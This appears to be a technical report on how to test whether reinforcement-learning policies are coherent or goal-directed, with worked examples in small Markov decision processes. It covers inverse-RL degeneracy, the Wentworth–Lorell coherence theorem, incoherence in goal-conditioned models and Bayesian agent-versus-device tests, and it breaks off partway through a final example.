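# Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in Reinforcement-Learning Policies: Tests in Small Markov Decision Processes

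## Policies, rewards and why almost any behaviour fits some goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent can be in. People often describe such a policy as pursuing a goal. This description is hard to disprove, because almost any behaviour perfectly serves some goal. Researchers have therefore proposed tests of coherence (roughly, whether a policy's choices contradict one another) and of goal-directedness (how far a goal accounts for those choices). They have tried these tests mostly in environments small enough to write out in full.

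### The two-state example

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A reward function assigns a number to each state (a state reward) or to each transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state (a transition reward). Many textbooks include the reward function in the MDP. Keeping the two separate is more convenient here because the tests involve working back from behaviour to a reward that might explain it.

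An MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and go, is enough to show most of the difficulties. Stay is a self-loop that leaves the agent where it is, and go takes it to the other state. Nothing is random, so a policy is a pair of actions, with the action in A written first, and there are four policies. Under (stay, stay) the agent remains wherever it starts. Under (stay, go) it ends up in A, and under (go, stay) it ends up in B. Under (go, go) it alternates forever. Most people would probably say that (go, stay) looks like an attempt to be in B, and would hesitate over (go, go).

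To call a policy optimal one needs a way to add up rewards over time. The convention is to multiply each reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The value V(s) of a state is the largest discounted total obtainable from it. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give the central condition on these values: if the agent behaves optimally, a state is worth exactly as much as the best action available there can be expected to bring in. This is the Bellman equation:

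V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum on the right, taken for one action, is the Q-value Q(s, a), and a Q-table lists the Q-values for all states and actions. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose the self-loop at B has a reward of 1, every other transition has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying at B has a value of 10. The best plan from A is to go to B, which has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Q-values are 8.1 for staying in A, 9 for going to B, 10 for staying in B and 8.1 for leaving it. The optimal policy is (go, stay).

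The optimal policy depends on the discount rate as well as the rewards. If the self-loop at A has a reward of 0.5, staying in A for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and moving to B is worth γ/(1 − γ), so leaving A is better only if γ is above 0.5. With these rewards, the optimal policy is still (go, stay) at γ = 0.9, but it is (stay, stay) at γ = 0.4.

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can solve the Bellman equation directly. One that doesn't can still learn the Q-table by trial and error, and the best-known method for this is Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves the entry for the state and action it just tried some fraction of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted best entry for the state it reached. For example, suppose that only the self-loop at B has a reward, the table starts at zero and the fraction is one half. Staying at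 B twice raises the entry for that action to 0.5 and then to 0.975. Going from A to B once then raises the entry for that move to about 0.44, although the move itself has no reward. With enough tries of every action, the entries settle at the four values above. In larger environments, training usually stops well before the entries settle, and the resulting policy may be optimal for the reward the programmer wrote, nearly optimal for it, or a better fit to some other reward. So it can make sense to ask what a trained policy's goal is even when the training reward is known.

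### Rewards that fit any policy

Every policy is optimal for some transition reward, so being optimal for one does not rule out any policy. One such reward gives 1 to each transition that follows from the policy's own action and 0 to every other transition. No agent can earn more than 1 per step, and the policy earns 1 at every step, so it is optimal. A deterministic policy is also the only optimal one, because its action in each state has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), while any other action misses one reward and has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ). The gap is exactly 1 in every state, whatever the discount rate or number of states. For (go, go), this reward is 1 for each move between A and B and 0 for staying, so with γ at 0.9 going has a Q-value of 10 and staying has 9. A policy that randomises is also optimal if every action it sometimes takes gets the 1, but it is then no longer the only optimal policy.

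The other trivial case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every action is then as good as every other, and all four policies are optimal. The problem has been familiar since Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to recover reward functions from observed optimal behaviour. They named the difficulty "degeneracy": a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They also characterised that set. For state rewards, written as a vector R, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

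(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of discounted total rewards the agent gets by following π from each state. The condition is that a never leads somewhere better than π does, as measured by these totals. If R is zero or any other constant, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every policy in every environment.

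Amin and Singh also point out a limit on all the tests. An agent with a constant reward can do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do. Any test guaranteed to identify the first agent as having no goal must therefore misjudge the second.

The tailor-made reward is the more stub­born of the two.

A test can rule out the zero reward by requiring the policy to be strictly better than other policies. Ng and Russell similarly proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. The tailor-made reward easily meets this requirement, since it separates the policy from the others in every state. There are also other alternatives to a sensible-looking reward. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any transition reward, for an arbitrary function Φ of the state, doesn't change which policy is optimal, so any optimal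 policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

The fact that almost any behaviour fits some goal matters mainly because it is a problem for a well-known argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from results showing that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values for no gain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the usual illustration. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and less money. An agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it assigns to outcomes. Many people concluded that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals, and would be dangerous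 if its goals differed from ours.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion does not follow. Grace (2021) retells his objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, using a creature that only twitches on the ground. If we assign utility 1 to whatever the creature does in each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else, the creature maximises expected utility. This is the same construction as the tailor-made reward, applied to whole histories instead of single transitions. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, we cannot predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises one. A notion of goal-directedness that covers all behaviour also cannot support a warning about danger, since plenty of behaviour is harmless.

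Grace accepts the objection's logic but disputes its relevance on two grounds. First, the objection concerns what coherence implies, whereas forecasting depends on what is probable. Coherence could make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out. Second, an agent is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, because coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce the behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it had at $5. The program may have wanted that exact sequence. But if it wanted its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighed the two differently each time, both the program and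 its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

Grace guesses that such changes would usually leave an agent with much the same concerns, pursued with less waste, and would rarely leave it devoted to one particular series of twitches. This seems plausible to us for agents that already have something like preferences. As Grace says, the strength of the pressure is unknown, and humans are still reliably inconsistent on some well-known choice problems after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, the pressure changes an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, is moved by that loss to become consistent, and can alter its own preferences.

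The two positions are closer than the essays' titles suggest. Shah argued against the step from "intelligent" to "has goals at all", while the pressure Grace describes acts on agents that already have goals to some degree. Neither gives a way to tell whether a given system has any goals. Grace concedes in a footnote that it is not entirely clear when an inner mechanism counts as a preference, and suggests that it depends on whether the mechanism tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This criterion is largely about behaviour, so we still have to decide which behaviours count.

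### Making the question testable

Researchers have tried three main ways of making the claim "this policy pursues a goal" informative. The simplest is to restrict what the goal may be about. If rewards may depend only on states, for instance, (go, go) cannot be strictly optimal, because leaving A requires B to be the better state and leaving B requires the opposite. The restriction needs to be justified, though, because a guard who walks back and forth between two doors behaves exactly like (go, go) and has a good reason to do so.

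Another approach considers every reward function but weights them by a prior, a probability distribution fixed in advance, and measures how likely a reward drawn from it is to make the policy optimal. The tailor-made reward still exists, but it contributes only as much as its weight under the prior. The result is a matter of degree and depends on the prior, which has no obviously correct choice.

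One can also score how well a goal predicts the policy's actions, compared with an alternative such as pure chance or a fixed table of responses. This gives partial credit to a policy that pursues a goal imperfectly. But a reward designed to fit the policy predicts its actions perfectly, so the scorer still has to restrict which goals are allowed or penalise complicated ones. The three approaches therefore overlap.

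The idea of judging goals by prediction comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring, but this fails in conditions that stop the clock from working properly. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really is a believer, and the *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards". Dennett applies the strategy to chess computers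 and, more modestly, to thermostats. A test built on this idea needs only behaviour and a rival explanation to compare with, and like Dennett's account it will count some very simple devices as having goals.

Authors define the main terms differently, which explains some apparent disagreements. For AI Impacts, coherence means that preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Some work on MDPs uses the word for a ratio of probabilities, so that one policy can be more coherent than another. In this report, it means the absence of self-contradiction, in the sense that a policy can be optimal for some non-trivial goal of a stated kind. Shah left "goal-directed" to intuition. Grace takes that usage to mean behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources, but prefers a more basic sense of the phrase. In this report, goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal of a stated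 kind accounts for what a policy does. "Agency" is the loosest of the three terms. Some authors mean only that a system is better described as a planner than as a mechanism, while others include keeping options open or seeking power. A policy can also be highly goal-directed without being coherent. If it heads for one place from ninety-nine states and turns away from it in the hundredth, it may fail a strict test of coherence, even though the goal of reaching that place predicts nearly everything the agent does.

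## Theorems that detect a policy contradicting itself

The tailor-made reward works because it can reward each action as the agent takes it. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) proposed a test that removes this possibility. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and only its final state has value. A policy passes if it is optimal for at least one assignment of values to the final states, excluding those that give every state the same value. An early action then matters only through its effect on the final state, and some policies contradict themselves.

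### Value tables and the cookie cycle

Wentworth begins with the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and stores its results to save time. If 3, 5 and 11 appear in a row in the store, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell without checking the other entries. He calls a store coherent when every such small group of entries is consistent.

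He then applies the idea to a game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or use a fourth rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would leave the range does nothing. Only the final number counts, and each number has some score. The value of holding a number at a given time is the best final score the player can still reach, so it must equal the highest value among the numbers one move away. From 23 the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The entry for 23 at time 5 must therefore equal the largest of the entries for those four numbers at time 6. This is the Bellman equation without immediate rewards or discounting:

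V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step

The scores appear only in the equations for the final time, so an observer can find a contradiction in the earlier equations without knowing what the player wants. Q-learning also produces a table of values, and researchers have run a related check on tables trained for a simulated taxi.

A system can act on a table that breaks these equations and still maximise a function of the final state, so Wentworth's conclusion that it does not is slightly too strong. For example, adding 5 to every entry for one time step breaks the equations, but the same moves still have the highest values, so the player does exactly as well as before. Many agents also have no such table to inspect. It is therefore more useful to start from the policy and look for any table of values that could explain it.

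Wentworth's example of a policy that no table explains involves three foods. If the agent has a cookie at time 1, it swaps it for a carrot when it could have kept it. If it has a carrot, it swaps it for a pizza, and if it has a pizza, it swaps it for a cookie. What follows depends on the treatment of ties, for which he gives two rules:

- Ties forbidden: the agent always takes the option with the highest value, and randomises if several share it. An agent that reliably makes the same choice therefore cannot be facing a tie.
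- Ties allowed: the agent never takes an option with a lower value over one with a higher value, but it may do anything when the values are equal.

If ties are forbidden, a carrot at time 2 must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. A cookie would then be worth more than itself, so no assignment of values works. If ties are allowed, "more than" becomes "at least as much as", so the three foods must have equal values. Other foods could still have different values, so the cycle rules out every non-constant assignment only if it includes everything the agent could end up with.

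Unlike the fruit trader, this agent pays nothing for its swaps. Its choices do not serve any preference about what it ends up with, whether or not someone exploits them.

### The toy theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, generalized the example to deterministic MDPs, in which the current state and action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. They proved that the policies that are optimal only when all final states have the same value are exactly those whose contradictory choices connect all the final states.

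The proof starts with the assumption that the policy is optimal for some final values. Working backwards from the end with the equation above gives V(s, t) for every earlier time. An optimal agent always moves to a state with the highest V among those within reach.

Suppose the agent can reach both X and Y in one step from either of two different states, and that it moves to X from one state and to Y from the other, arriving at time t in both cases. Moving to X implies that V(X, t) is at least V(Y, t), and moving to Y implies the reverse, so the two values must be equal.

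This equality at an intermediate time implies one between final states. Since the policy is optimal, the final state it reaches from X is worth V(X, t) and the one it reaches from Y is worth V(Y, t), so the two final states must have the same value. If one contradiction implies that the first and second final states have the same value, and another implies this for the second and third, then all three have the same value. If such equalities link every final state, the policy can be optimal only if all final states have the same value.

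For the converse, if the chains don't connect everything, we can group final states that must have equal values and rank the groups so that the agent never ends up in a lower group when it could have reached a higher one. Using each group's rank as its value makes the policy optimal. The ranking exists only if longer cycles also count as contradictions, as Wentworth and Lorell note in passing. In the cookie cycle, the agent never makes opposite choices between the same two foods, but its three choices together still force the three foods to have equal values.

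We can turn the proof into a mechanical check. For every decision, we find the final state the agent reaches and the final states it would have reached by making a different move and then returning to its policy. We draw an arrow from the first state to each of the others to mean that the first is worth at least as much. The policy fails if we can get from every final state to every other by following arrows.

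Wentworth and Lorell leave out random transitions but expect them to be easy to add. The arrows then become inequalities between expected values. If U lists the final values, T is the number of steps and the policy π does not depend on time, then π is optimal if and only if

(P_π − P_a) P_πᵏ U ≥ 0

for every action a and every number k of remaining steps from 0 to T − 1. Like Ng and Russell's condition for state rewards, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) restates for costs, this is a finite set of linear inequalities, so standard software can either find non-constant final values that satisfy them or establish that there are none.

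The theorem also has an approximate version. If the agent always gets within ε of the best final value it could reach, opposite choices between X and Y imply only that the final states it reaches from X and Y differ in value by at most ε, not that the values are equal. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer the criticism that real agents are never exactly optimal.

The answer is weaker for long cycles, because the small differences add up. For example, an agent choosing among eleven foods worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0 might always swap its food for the next one down, and swap the worst for the best. Its choices form a complete cycle, so it fails the exact test. With one decision left, it loses at most 1, a tenth of the range. With ten decisions left, an agent that starts with the best food ends up with the worst.

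### How strict the test is

In the two-state example, the agent can reach both states from either one, and the last decision determines whether a policy passes. Under (stay, go), the agent ends in A wherever it is, which is optimal if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. With the values reversed, (go, stay) is optimal, so both policies pass. Under (stay, stay), the agent chooses A over B when it is in A, and B over A when it is in B. Both choices are optimal only if the two states have equal value, so the policy fails. The policy (go, go) fails for the same reason, since the agent chooses B when it is in A and A when it is in B.

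Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a policy that contradicts itself is always staying in the current state, even when the agent could move. Such an agent acts as though every state were the best one. A policy can therefore fail the test without producing erratic behaviour.

The argument extends to n states that are all one step from each other. Whichever state the agent makes its last move from, the target of that move must be worth at least as much as every other state. All targets therefore share the highest value. If some state is never a target, it can have a lower value, and the policy passes. A policy fails only if every state is a target, which means that no two states share a target and the policy is a permutation of the states. Of the nⁿ deterministic policies that ignore time, n! are permutations.

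If ties are not allowed, the target must have a strictly higher value than every other state, so the policy must choose the same target in every state, and only n policies pass.

| States | Policies | Fail with ties allowed | Pass with ties forbidden (last decision only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 3 (11%) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 (3.8%) | 5 (0.16%) |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3,628,800 (0.036%) | 10 (one in a billion) |

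The last column holds only for the final decision. One step earlier, an agent whose goal is to end in A can still get there from anywhere, so all states are equally valuable. The rule then requires the agent to randomise, so a deterministic policy such as (stay, go) fails. With two or more decisions to make, no deterministic policy passes in this environment. That seems a poor reason to call an agent incoherent, so the rule that allows ties is the more sensible of the two.

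But that rule is extremely lenient. With ten states, a randomly chosen policy passes 99.96% of the time. For example, a policy passes if it stays put in nine states and moves from the tenth to the first, because this is optimal for an agent that only wants to avoid ending in the tenth state. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of a goal, although failing is informative. Because the result is only pass or fail, it also can't distinguish this policy from one that heads for a single state from everywhere. Measures such as the sampling ratio, which compares a policy's probability under two ways of generating policies, give a graded score instead.

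This leniency bears on a dispute about what the theorem means for AI. Wentworth and Lorell offer it as a reply to the complaint that any system maximises some utility function. They write that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff", and they think people who make the complaint usually don't know this. (A footnote exempts Shah, who says he knew the argument was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.) A commenter on the theorem objected that the argument then depends entirely on the restriction to specific goals. The commenter said that a system with a simple goal for the distant future may well be frightening, but that we still need a reason to expect training to produce one. Wentworth answered that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it maximised a utility function over distant outcomes. The commenter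 granted that such planners are more worrying, but thought it too large a step from having plans and preferences about a resource to single-mindedly maximising it. The counts support the commenter on this point, because an agent can pass with very weak preferences about how things end.

### Where the test stops working

A policy can contradict itself only if different routes lead to the same state. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Xu considered forest-shaped environments, in which an agent can never return to a state and there is at most one path between any two states. Every policy passes the coherence test in these environments. If there is a single starting state, for example, we can assign a value of 1 to the final state the policy reaches and 0 to all the others. The policy takes the only path to that state, and every choice off that path is worth 0.

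The usual way to describe a language model as an agent produces such an environment. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A given text can arise in only one way, so every language model passes, whatever it writes, which Xu called unsatisfying.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion of the theorem, and Wentworth replied that it was "technically correct". Another reader showed that redescribing an environment can create the problem. Suppose a building has two doors, and a visitor can reach either of two prize rooms from each door. A visitor who picks room 1 from the front door and room 2 from the side door fails the test. If the state also records which door the visitor used, there are four final states instead of two, and the contradiction disappears. Recording the full history in the state does the same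 for (go, go). An agent that starts in A and takes two steps can then finish with the history AAA, AAB, ABB or ABA, and (go, go) is optimal if only alternating histories have value. Assigning value this way is equivalent to using the tailor-made reward again.

Byrnes regards this as mostly a technicality, because in the real world there are many ways to reach what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same outcome. In his example, someone who cares about what a ledger contains in 2050 could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. That seems right for most practical purposes, but it means that whoever applies the test must first decide which differences between outcomes count, and the theorem gives no criterion for this.

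A related objection is that people care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up. In a comment on the earlier post, Byrnes describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity. Bob might take a longer route out of debt than necessary, and a test based only on his final bank balance would give the wrong result. Wentworth excludes such concerns because they make the test trivial. He explained in the comments that any table of values can be produced by some short-term reward. An arbitrary table V satisfies the Bellman equation if the reward for each move from s to s′ is V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1).

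A reply in the discussion of the theorem offers a compromise between these positions. Rewards along the way are acceptable if they are sparse, leaving plenty of "empty space" where nothing brings an immediate reward. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, one could test Bob's financial choices when his honour isn't at stake. Failing a test that covers everything he does would show only that he doesn't care exclusively about the final outcome.

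The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, and Wentworth and Lorell say that dropping this assumption "completely destroys" the proof. An agent with partial information can't choose differently in states that look the same to it, and it may act partly to store information for later, so the values of the states no longer determine what it should do. Suppose that the agent in the two-state example can't tell A from B, wants to end in B, has one move left and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is in A. It should go, which succeeds with probability 0.7. It would do the same in either state, so its policy is (go, go), which the test rejects. The only other deterministic policy available to it is (stay, stay), which the test also rejects.

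### Acting on one's own later behaviour

An agent whose goal is known can also contradict itself by choosing its next action as if someone less competent would take over afterwards. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identified this problem in agents built from models that predict behaviour. To build such an agent, one trains a model on records of many players, conditions it on the current game ending in success, and takes whatever action it predicts.

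*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both trails fork. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest branches are slower and succeed with probability 3/4. If earlier runners made every choice at random, half of those on the ridge succeeded and three quarters of those in the forest did. Among the successful runners, 2/5 therefore took the ridge and 3/5 the forest, so an agent that imitates them will choose the forest 60% of the time. But every successful runner on the ridge took the safe branch, so the agent would also take it and be certain to succeed. The agent favors the forest only because half of the earlier runners on the ridge took the branch to the chasm, which it would never take.

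To measure this, Karwowski and Douglas use rewards of zero or less, and treat exp(r) as the probability that a step goes well. Success means that every step goes well. They define soft versions of the Q-function and the value function:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V^π(s′)]

V^π(s) = log E[exp Q^π(s, a)], with a drawn from π

Here exp Q^π(s, a) is the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π, however good or bad that policy is. The ordinary Q-value is instead defined for the best possible behaviour after the action.

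A function f then converts the Q-values in each state into action probabilities, with at least as much probability for an action of higher value. A policy is f-coherent if these are the probabilities with which it already acts. The incoherence κ measures the distance between the two, summed over the steps of the game and averaged over the states that the agent actually visits:

κ_f(π) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π^{Q,f}(·|sₜ))]

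Here π^{Q,f} is the policy that f prescribes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two are the same. The usual choice of f makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/δ), where δ is called the temperature. As the temperature rises, the agent goes from almost always taking the best action to acting nearly at random.

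The imitating runner now succeeds with probability 1 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest. At δ = 1, a coherent runner would choose them in that proportion, with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7. The imitator chooses them with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, which gives an incoherence of about 0.06.

A coherent policy need not be optimal. The coherent runner still takes the forest three times in seven, although the ridge is better. Lowering the temperature fixes this, but it does not fix a runner who always takes the forest and would take the branch to the chasm if ever on the ridge. Because of that second habit, the runner is right to avoid the ridge. Since the runner never reaches the ridge, the habit adds nothing to κ, and the policy can be perfectly coherent while succeeding only 3/4 of the time.

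This gap would close if the agent had to take the best action in every state, including those it never visits. Working backwards from the final step shows that an agent that always responds correctly to its own later behaviour is optimal. In a deterministic environment, Wentworth's test amounts to checking whether any non-constant final values would make the policy coherent in this stricter sense. Karwowski and Douglas instead take the reward as given and measure how far the agent's choices are from responding correctly to its own later behaviour.

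### What retraining does

As a remedy, Karwowski and Douglas study retraining the model on its own actions. After each round, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to π(a|s) exp Q^π(s, a), so actions that more often led to success become more common. They prove that the probability of success never falls from one round to the next. If the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, the process converges to an optimal policy. Douglas and colleagues had already shown this convergence for a somewhat narrower class of problems.

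In the mountain race, the original random runners succeed 62.5% of the time. The first round produces the imitator, which takes the ridge with probability 0.40 and succeeds 85% of the time. The probability of taking the ridge rises to 0.47 after the second round, 0.54 after the third, and about 0.90 after the tenth, when the success rate is 97%. Most of the improvement comes in the first round, when the agent learns to take the safe branch. The agent needs several more rounds to learn that taking the safe branch makes the ridge a good choice.

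When transitions are deterministic, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as multiplying all the rewards by k and conditioning the original model on success once. A developer can therefore get the same policy by optimising more during training or by sampling more selectively when using the model. The equivalence no longer holds when transitions are random. In Karwowski and Douglas's counterexample, two rounds of retraining give one action a probability of 25/61 (0.410), while doubling the rewards gives it 7/17 (0.412), so the difference is small in this case.

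Karwowski and Douglas state that incoherence vanishes as the number of rounds grows and the temperature falls to zero together, and they found that it does not vanish if either stays fixed. In their experiments at a fixed temperature, it first declined and later rose again. The same happens in the mountain race at δ = 1, because the coherent probability of taking the ridge stays at 4/7, or 0.57, while retraining pushes the actual probability towards 1. Incoherence drops to about 0.002 after three rounds and is back up to 0.26 after ten, although the agent is still improving. The number of rounds and the temperature also have to change at compatible rates. If the temperature falls much faster than the runner stops choosing the forest, incoherence in this example grows without bound.

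This matters for their proposal to monitor training by measuring incoherence. They generated 140 small random environments and retrained a random policy four times in each. Higher returns went with lower incoherence, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each environment and 0.86 across the pooled data. But four rounds at δ = 1 may cover only the early phase in which both improve, so someone who kept measuring at the same temperature could mistake later progress for a fault.

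Douglas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network trained to play noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play random opponents. Then they fine-tuned it twice on games it had played itself. Its average score when moving first, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Their estimate of its incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. They had expected the play to improve, and had noted beforehand that their theory predicts greater coherence only in the limit.

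All 140 random environments were trees. In the deterministic ones, every policy would pass the final-state test, because no two routes lead to the same state. Incoherence still varies between policies there, since an agent can misjudge its own future. To measure incoherence, however, the observer must already know the reward.

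## Bayesian tests of whether a system is an agent or a device

An observer who doesn't know the reward can still ask whether some plausible goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They started from Dennett's stances but left out the design stance, so a system can be described in two ways. The device description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and the agent description is a goal plus the assumption that the system pursues it reasonably well.

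Any system can be described as an agent or as a device, so the tests compare how well each description predicts its behavior and how simple each one is. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent. It can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

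### The two mixtures

Suppose a system has received inputs x and produced outputs y over T steps. The observer chooses a class of devices, gives each device d a prior weight w_d, and averages the probabilities that they assign to the observed outputs. The observer then does the same for a class of goals u:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

Here π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would have acted this way. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, so Bayes' rule gives

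P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

If agents never made mistakes, a single wasted step would rule out a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They don't fix the error rate ε, but average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If there are A actions, exactly one of which is best in each state, and the agent took the best action T₊ times and another action T₋ times, the average is

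π_u(y | x) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T₊) · (A − 1)^T₋]

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ steps out of T. For an agent that never errs, this comes to 1/(T + 1).

### Trajectories in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so there was no trained policy and no correct answer to check the method against.

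The agent class had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues solved the MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon. The devices had much less information to act on, only their last move and what was in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons). This makes 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion tables that assign one of four moves to each context. The devices could also err, and the mixture learned how often each move followed each context. If a move had followed a context k times in n visits, its predicted probability on the next visit was (k + 1)/(n + 4).

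The middle columns below give the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the moves. A lower value means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 changes the odds between two mixtures by a factor of about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Devices | Agents | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
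| Inefficient route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Changing target on the way, one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | almost 0 |
| Changing target on the way, goals may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The results for the circles and the direct route are what most people would expect, but the result for the blue balloon is more surprising. The triangle took 66 steps to reach it when the fastest path takes 36, yet the evidence for "agent" was stronger than for the direct route to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. The posterior measures how much evidence there is for a goal rather than how goal-directed the system is, so a long, inefficient pursuit can score higher than a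 short, optimal one.

The method classified the wall-following triangle as a device because a simple reaction to walls predicts its moves well, although Orseau and colleagues say that one may be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. Staying near walls also wasn't one of the four goals, so the method would have given the same answer for a cleaning robot that was trying to cover the edges of the room.

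For the trajectory with a change of target, the result depends heavily on the class of agents considered. If the agent must have one goal throughout, the likelihoods favour "device" by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the odds became several hundred trillion to one in favour of "agent". If no switch occurs, allowing for one raises the negative log-likelihood only slightly, by at most ln(t + 1). We think the switching model describes people better, since they do change their minds, but an observer who hadn't thought of it would have been very confident that the system was a device.

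For the random moves, the posterior probability of "device" was 0.92, but guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The posterior only compares the two explanations with each other, so it can strongly favor one even when both are bad. It therefore makes sense to report the likelihoods as well, next to the score for pure chance.

### The two-state example

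In the two-state example, let the goals be "be at A" and "be at B", with weight 1/2 each, and let an agent take the right action with probability 0.95. The devices are the four lookup tables, which have weight 1/4 each and never err. Suppose the system starts in B, goes to A and stays there.

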